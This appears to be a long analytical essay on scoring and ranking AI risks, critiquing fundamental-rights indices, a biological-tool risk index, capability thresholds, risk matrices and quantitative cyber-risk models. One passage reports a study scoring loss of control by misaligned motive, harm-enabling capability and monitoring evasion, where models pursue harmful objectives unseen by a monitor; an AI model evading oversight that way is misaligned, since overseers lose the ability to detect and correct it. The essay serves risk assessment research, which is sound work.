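The Institute reports that it stress-tested the distribution of index numbers and calibrated it to be precautionary. These steps can show whether the formula gives the ratings its designers wanted, but not whether systems with high numbers go on to do more harm. The Institute calls the results provisional. In the fuller impact assessment that follows, severity determines the priorities, and likelihood is at most a secondary factor.

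### One index for each right

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before deploying it. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) proposes a method for this and criticises several earlier ones, including the Turing Institute's.

In Mantelero's method, experts build a separate index for each affected right. They make four judgements, each on a four-level scale from low to very high: the probability of a bad outcome, the exposure (the share of the relevant group that it could affect), the gravity of the harm, and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it. One matrix combines probability and exposure into likelihood, another combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into the index for that right. The assessor can plot the indices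 on a radial chart to see which rights need attention first, choose measures to reduce the risk, and then rate it again.

The method does not combine the ratings for different rights into a total. Mantelero argues that the law considers each right independently, so good protection of one cannot compensate for harm to another. For example, a credit-scoring system that discriminates is not acceptable just because it keeps personal data safe. Competing interests can sometimes justify a restriction on a right, but the assessor weighs them only after rating the impact.

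The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire about automated decisions. According to Mantelero, it adds points from six areas to get a raw impact score. Effects on fundamental rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points, and data management for 44. A system with serious effects on rights can therefore get a modest total if it scores low in the other areas.

The Canadian tool also scores the measures taken to reduce the risk. If they earn less than 80% of the available points, the raw score stays the same, and above 80% it falls by 15%. A project with a raw score of 60 would stay at 60 with 79% of the mitigation points but drop to 51 with 81%. Mantelero objects that there is no evidence for either percentage.

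Some of Mantelero's criticisms of the Turing Institute's index concern its scales. Severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4, and the Institute does not explain why it chose that ratio. The gravity scale ties the degree of harm to its duration, so a catastrophic harm is always irreversible and a "serious" one always temporary, though a serious harm can also be irreversible. Mantelero also notes that the Institute's printed matrix omits a severity of 2, which the formula can produce when a minor harm affects between 10,001 and 100,000 people.

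Another criticism, made by Mantelero, is that an index should measure the proportion of a group affected rather than the absolute number of people. If a health system's AI discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the Institute's scale would give them the lowest score. But if the index used proportions, a system that harmed a tenth of a group of 10 million would get a lower exposure rating than the one that harmed all 5,000 patients, although it would harm 200 times as many people. Proportions help an assessor find out whether a system singles out a group, but absolute numbers are better for comparing total harm.

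Mantelero also wants labels instead of numbers, because nobody can measure damage to a right precisely. Labels prevent users from treating the rating as a measured quantity, which was one of the IEC's worries. But someone still has to decide which combinations are worse, such as whether high gravity with low effort to reverse it is worse than low gravity with high effort, and that decision can be as arbitrary as a formula. The three matrices also lose a lot of information, since they reduce 256 combinations of the four judgements to four ratings.

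The method lets experts design the matrices for each case, because fixed ones are unlikely to fit every use of AI. As a result, a "high" in one assessment may not match a "high" in another, and an organisation assessing its own system could choose matrices that favour it. To guard against this, Mantelero requires a record of every choice made in designing the matrices. The only evidence for the method is positive feedback on how it combines factors, given at three expert meetings between 2022 and 2024. This feedback suggests that specialists found the approach reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the method identifies the systems that go on to violate rights.

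### The Global Risk Index for biological tools

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, built an index that rates AI tools instead of individual harms. Their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools covers software that can speed up drug and vaccine research but could also be misused. It is meant to identify the tools that most need deeper assessment.

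*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools, and narrowed these to 57 at the frontier. They assessed each one for capabilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability, then gave it a composite score.

Each tool receives one of three ratings. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were Red (high concern) and 15 were Amber (warranting case-by-case follow-up). Zakaria describes the same two groups as "recommended action" (23%) and "consider action" (26%), with no immediate action required for the remaining 51%. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. The researchers had selected advanced tools, so the share of Red ratings among all 1,131 tools would probably be lower.

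Zakaria's slides do not give the formula for the composite score, but the choice of formula could greatly affect how tools rank. Suppose one tool scores 5 for capability and 1 for availability, and another scores 3 for both. Adding the scores produces a tie, while multiplying them ranks the second tool higher. A rule that flags any tool with the top capability score would put the first tool ahead.

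A powerful tool that outsiders cannot get adds little risk of misuse today, which favours multiplying. But availability can increase quickly, and as Zakaria notes, nobody can recall a tool after an open release. This favours flagging capable tools early, while their developers can still restrict access.

Outsiders also cannot check individual ratings, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people who might misuse the tools. The precaution is reasonable, but it meant that Manlangit and colleagues had to build a substitute list from a public database to study how well US and UK rules cover the tools in one category. They found 42 models from US institutions and 11 from UK ones, but could not tell which of these the index had rated,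 or how.

Neither RAND nor Zakaria reports a check of the ratings against outcomes. Bush fire and credit ratings can be validated that way, but it is hardly possible here because it would require many cases of serious misuse. A more practical check would be to test some tools from each colour in depth and see whether the Red ones were more capable. The sample would have to include tools rated as needing no immediate action, because testing only Red and Amber tools would not reveal which dangerous ones the index missed.

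RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, which will update the assessments continuously. Automated web searches will look for new tools, and a specialised language model will process their technical descriptions and help screen them before experts review them. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. Continuous updates should help the assessments keep up with the field, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. But automation will also repeat any scoring error across many more tools.

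The Observatory will also offer a calculator. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and get an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND describes the estimate as calibrated but says it will not function as a safety certificate. That caution seems wise, since developers could change their answers until the score fell.

### Risk scores and capability levels

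The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps AI companies comply with the AI Act, largely lets companies choose how to estimate risk. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society. The estimate may be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and may be expressed as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One company could therefore report a risk as "moderate" while another reported a distribution of possible losses, and only the second would let readers calculate expected harm.

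The Code also asks companies to define tiers, based on what a model can do, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers resemble the capability levels in the companies' own safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model would be Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also commits to having them in place during development.

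Capability levels are ordered categories, like the points on a severity scale, but OpenAI does not add or multiply them to produce an index. A low level in biology therefore cannot offset a Critical one in cybersecurity, and the problems with arithmetic on ordinal scores do not arise. A level is also easier to check than a risk score, because testers can give the model tasks that require the ability, whereas there are few outcomes against which to check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The tests can still be wrong, for example if they are too easy or fail to bring out everything the model can do.

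A capability level leaves out most of the steps between ability and harm. Two models with the same hacking ability have the same capability level, even if anyone can download one while the other runs only on its developer's closely monitored servers. The downloadable model is probably much riskier. Mantelero makes a similar objection to a Dutch government method that sets conditions for using an algorithm according to how seriously it would infringe a right, without considering how likely the infringement is.

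The Global Risk Index is meant to fill part of this gap by combining capability with maturity and availability, which again requires a formula. Without a combination like this, capability levels can trigger safeguards in each area, but they cannot show whether a Critical rating in cybersecurity is a larger risk than a High rating in biology.

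## Whether scores can rank catastrophic AI risks

A score that covered every area would help a government decide whether cyberattacks or biological weapons deserve more of its attention. But nobody can check a ranking of AI catastrophes in the way that lenders check credit scores. The argument against such rankings has three premises:

1. A score ranks risks correctly only if its scales and formula fit the underlying probabilities and harms.
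2. Only validation can show that they fit.
3. AI catastrophes provide no outcomes to validate against.

If all three premises are true, a ranking of AI catastrophes by score could still be right, but nobody would have a reason to trust it over another ranking. The first two premises are too strong, and the third is true of catastrophes but not of the events that might lead to them.

### How well a score has to fit

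A poorly fitting score can still rank some risks correctly. If one risk is both more likely and more severe than another, no sensible formula will rank it lower. Defenders of scoring can also argue that scores only need to separate extreme risks from ordinary ones, so small errors don't matter.

Whether scores can rank catastrophic AI risks depends on how large the assessors' errors are. Suppose a five-by-five matrix has tenfold bands on both axes, scores each axis from 1 to 5, and adds the two scores. If the inputs are correct, two risks are always in the right order when their totals differ by at least two. But if an assessor might place each likelihood one band too high or too low, the totals must differ by at least four to guarantee the right order. Since totals run from 2 to 10, that is half the range.

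The scales also have to distinguish extreme risks from ordinary ones, and some don't. In Gipiškis and colleagues' 1-to-5 scheme, the top severity level starts at one death. The table assumes likelihoods of 60% for band 4 and 5% for band 2 because the scheme leaves the middle bands undefined.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 4 (60%) | 5 | 20 | 0.6 |
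| A million deaths | 2 (5%) | 5 | 10 | 50,000 |

The first risk scores twice as high, although the second has more than 80,000 times the expected harm. Here the scores fail at the task that their defenders consider essential. The most severe AI risks are presumably also the rarest, and Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when more severe risks are rarer.

A longer severity scale would help. If it added one point for every tenfold increase in deaths, the million-death risk would have severity 11. That risk would then rank just ahead if the scores were multiplied, by 22 to 20, and ahead by 13 to 9 if they were added. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a scheme that runs from one death to more than 500 million, with likelihoods from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹². Such scales remove the ceiling on severity, but an assessor using them has to distinguish a one-in-a-million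 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance for something that has never happened.

### Splitting one risk into many

A risk's score also depends on how finely the assessor divides the risk. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a certain disaster, and each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, with band 5 for chances of 10% or more and band 4 for chances from 1% up to 10%. Listed as a single entry, the disaster is in band 5. If the assessor instead lists ten mutually exclusive pathways to it, each with a 1% chance, every entry is in band 4.

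Another risk with the same severity and a 2% chance is also in band 4, so it ties with each pathway, although the ten pathways together are five times as likely. If the disaster were split into twenty pathways of 0.5% each, every pathway would rank below the other risk.

An assessor cannot recover the rating of an overall risk by adding or averaging the ratings of its parts. If a band 5 risk is split into ten band 4 entries, their ratings add up to 40 and average 4. Converting the bands into probabilities first doesn't help much, because the ten entries could have a combined probability of anything from 10% to almost 100%.

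Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, warn about this problem and advise companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail. This is hard with AI catastrophes because they have no natural unit. A team that has studied AI takeover for years might list thirty routes to it but only two to an engineered pandemic. Each takeover entry would then have a lower rating simply because the team had thought about takeover more.

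*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can look improbable in a single interaction with an AI system but probable over a year of interactions with many people. If a chatbot has a one-in-100-million chance of causing serious harm in any conversation and holds a billion conversations a year, it will cause about ten such harms a year.

### What needs validating

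The second premise does not allow for justifying a formula mathematically. When each point on the probability and severity scales represents a tenfold increase, adding the points approximates a ranking by expected harm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. No catastrophe has to happen to confirm this. But choosing a band for a risk, such as 1–10% rather than 0.01–0.1% for AI takeover, is a judgement about the world that mathematics cannot settle.

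The inputs therefore need validation, as does any formula that has no derivation, such as multiplying ordinal scores. Switching from scores to another method avoids the bad arithmetic that affects some scores, but unvalidated likelihoods are a problem for every method that uses them.

### Checking events short of catastrophe

Koessler and Schuett accept the third premise, noting that catastrophic AI risks have never materialised and most likely will not do so twice. Even a decade without a catastrophe would barely help anyone choose between yearly risk estimates of 1% and 0.1%, because it would have a 90% chance of happening if the first were right and a 99% chance if the second were.

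But researchers can check scores against intermediate events, such as incidents and test results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, did this with an index for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside effective control and people find it very hard or impossible to regain it. The index is

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion.

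The first factor is whether a model pursues aims that people did not intend, the second is whether it has the skills to cause serious harm, and the third is whether it can avoid detection. Huang and colleagues measured the factors with 29 tasks and multiplied them because loss of control requires all three. This gives the formula a rationale that the usual product of ordinal scores lacks.

Huang and colleagues then ran 13 models through 400 test cases in contained simulations. A model failed a case if it achieved a harmful objective without a monitoring system noticing. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models, and a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. When they compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score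 accounted for about a third of the variation.

This is a more direct check than any that the designers of the Turing Institute's index or the Global Risk Index have reported. But the test overlapped with the index it was checking. Each scenario combined one aspect of each factor, and a model could fail only by both achieving the objective and evading the monitor, so some correlation was likely. The simulations also do not measure how often such situations arise in real use or how much harm would follow. The score may therefore be useful for ranking models by how prone they are to this kind of failure, but it cannot rank loss of control against an engineered pandemic.

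Incident records have a similar gap. Ransomware data can show whether an estimate for ordinary cybercrime is reasonable, but an attack that shut down a continent's power grid might depend on steps that no recorded incident included.

### Simple scores against unaided judgement

An unvalidated score might still be better than the usual alternative, an expert's overall impression. Supporters of this view can cite a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes on simple linear scores, which multiply each factor by a weight and add the results. According to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a post on the Eight to Late blog, Dawes presented evidence that such scores outperform clinicians' intuition, even when the weights come from intuition. The post explains that people are good at identifying the important factors but worse at judging their net effect when the factors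 conflict.

Dawes could check clinical scores against outcomes, because each score applies to many similar patients and researchers can find out what happened to them. Possible AI catastrophes, by contrast, are few and unlike one another, and none has happened. Dawes's result gives some reason to expect a formula to be more consistent than a panel's impressions, but a formula can also be consistently wrong, for example if it treats a single death and a million deaths alike.

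The post also summarises a critique by Douglas Hubbard, who argues that common scoring methods may lead to much worse decisions than unaided judgement. Hubbard found that 75% of responses on five-point scales are 3 or 4. If this were true of both axes of a matrix, and the two scores were independent, 56% of risks would fall into four of the 25 cells.

In a comment under the post, Hubbard adds that ineffective methods can have a placebo effect, convincing users that the methods work. This is a good reason not to treat user satisfaction as validation. But Hubbard's broader claim also needs evidence from outcomes, and for AI catastrophes, nobody can yet show whether scores make rankings better or worse than unaided judgement.

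### The 2023 case for matrices

Koessler and Schuett wrote for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They reviewed techniques from the IEC's catalogue and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They set risk indices aside because they considered them similar to risk matrices but less common, and they "strongly" recommended matrices to any of these companies not already using them.

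Their reasons were mostly practical. Matrices are easy to use and to explain to leadership or auditors, and they let a company compare catastrophic risks with financial and reputational ones. Koessler and Schuett did not think the techniques they reviewed were sufficient for catastrophic risks, and they expected likelihood estimates to be highly speculative. Their position was reasonable in 2023, when the alternative was often no systematic comparison and the detailed quantitative models described below did not exist.

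They also suggested three repairs. The first was to add a "global" severity level above "catastrophic", a level that included a single death in an earlier AI risk matrix. The extra level isn't enough if the matrix multiplies likelihood by severity. With five levels from minor to global, the one-death risk in the earlier example would have severity 4 and score 16, while the million-death risk would have severity 5 and score only 10.

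The second repair, giving consequence more weight than likelihood, could correct that order. In Koessler and Schuett's example, a global risk gets top priority even with the third-highest likelihood, while a "major" risk (two levels below global) gets only second priority even at the highest likelihood. Someone still has to decide how much more weight consequence should get. The scale also puts all global risks at one severity level, whether they would kill a million people or everyone.

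The third repair was to replace likelihood with vulnerability, rated high, medium or low mainly by how well existing controls work. Vulnerability is easier to check than likelihood because testers can try to get past a safeguard. But the resulting matrix does not rank risks by expected harm, since two systems with equally weak safeguards are equally vulnerable even if attackers target one of them a thousand times as often. It can still show where to strengthen defences.

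### Qualitative judgement and risk modelling

AI catastrophes seem to be the kind of poorly understood risk for which the IEC prefers an openly qualitative approach. An assessor would describe how a catastrophe could happen, what evidence supports each step, and which safeguards might stop it. This can still produce a partial ranking, because some risks are worse than others in every respect, though the remaining pairs stay unranked. But a government with a limited budget has to choose anyway, and officials may then rank the risks in their heads, where nobody can examine their reasoning.

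Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, advocate risk modelling instead. Analysts build scenarios that trace each step from a source of risk to a harm, then estimate how likely and severe the steps are. Touzet and colleagues treat an AI model's capabilities as an input to this process, not as a measure of risk. They accept qualitative and semi-quantitative estimates in some cases but argue for at least some quantification, because analysts can break numerical estimates into parts, add related risks together, and compare the results with data. Krisper argued similarly for replacing matrices.

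They do not claim that numbers are necessarily more accurate, and they warn that people tend to give precise-looking figures too much weight. Historical data on AI risks are scarce, so experts have to supply many of the probabilities.

### A worked model of ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to sabotage of a power grid. For each one,

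expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues estimated that, without AI, about 10 groups carry out these attacks (plausible range 1 to 40) and each makes about 200 attempts a year (75 to 500). At a success rate of about 10%, which they used to work out the number of attempts, the groups would together succeed about 200 times a year.

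Readers can trace where these numbers came from. To get 10 groups, Murray and colleagues started with 80 candidates and assumed that 40% both steal data and encrypt it, and that 29% of those break in through software vulnerabilities. Several of their other sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 83% instead of 40% would have given 19 groups and doubled the expected damage. If Murray and colleagues had given only a likelihood score of 3 or 4, readers could not have found this disagreement or calculated its effect.

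The effect of AI is harder to estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts used a version of the Delphi technique to estimate how each part of the ransomware model would change if attackers had AI that could complete certain benchmark tasks. A language model role-playing five experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios. A simulation of the kind Krisper recommends then turned the estimated ranges into a distribution of yearly damage. With the best AI available in late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

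Murray and colleagues also had the language model estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare its estimates with those of the human experts. The two gave similar probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Ranking a scenario estimated by humans against one estimated by a language model could therefore give an order that depends on who made the estimates.

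The reductions in risk that AI seemed to bring in two scenarios are also doubtful. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the language model giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the largest losses and so lowered the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions but consider them useful for setting priorities, which seems optimistic for scenarios whose estimates are close together.

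### Whether expert probabilities escape the objections

Quantitative models avoid the faults that come from scoring scales. Analysts can validly multiply probabilities by damages, give a million deaths more weight than one, and add ten separate 1% pathways to get 10%. They can also test how much a result depends on each assumption.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link benchmark results to changes in real attacks, so the objection about validation remains. Their experts also sometimes made obvious mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. The method is also weak on extreme losses because it asks experts about average damage, which is hard to judge when rare disasters account for much of it.

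A second model shows which conclusions can hold despite such uncertainty. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated the harm from giving the public access to an AI model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They started with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central result was $67.9 billion of additional expected harm a year.

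That figure scales with the baseline, so the interval alone could put it anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. All of these figures are far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues used as a reference point, which they took from a California law. In that law, it refers to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. The result assumes that AI does nothing for defenders. If defensive AI cancelled all the extra harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, $18.25 billion would remain.

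The conclusion that public access would exceed the reference point is therefore fairly robust to these two assumptions, though it still depends on Anterola and colleagues' estimates of how much AI helps attackers. The model's ranking of attack types has much less support. Low-skill attacks account for 73% of the additional harm, but the authors chose how to divide the $500 billion among the types, and they describe the dominance of low-skill attacks as a modelling choice, not an independent finding.

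Cybercrime is also a favourable case because it happens constantly and leaves records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method that Murray and colleagues applied. The method is also meant to cover loss of control, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, but it has mostly been tested on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled threat would need a different approach. When Anterola and colleagues applied their model to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number, so the model cannot show whether the biological risk is larger or smaller than the $67.9 billion cyber risk.
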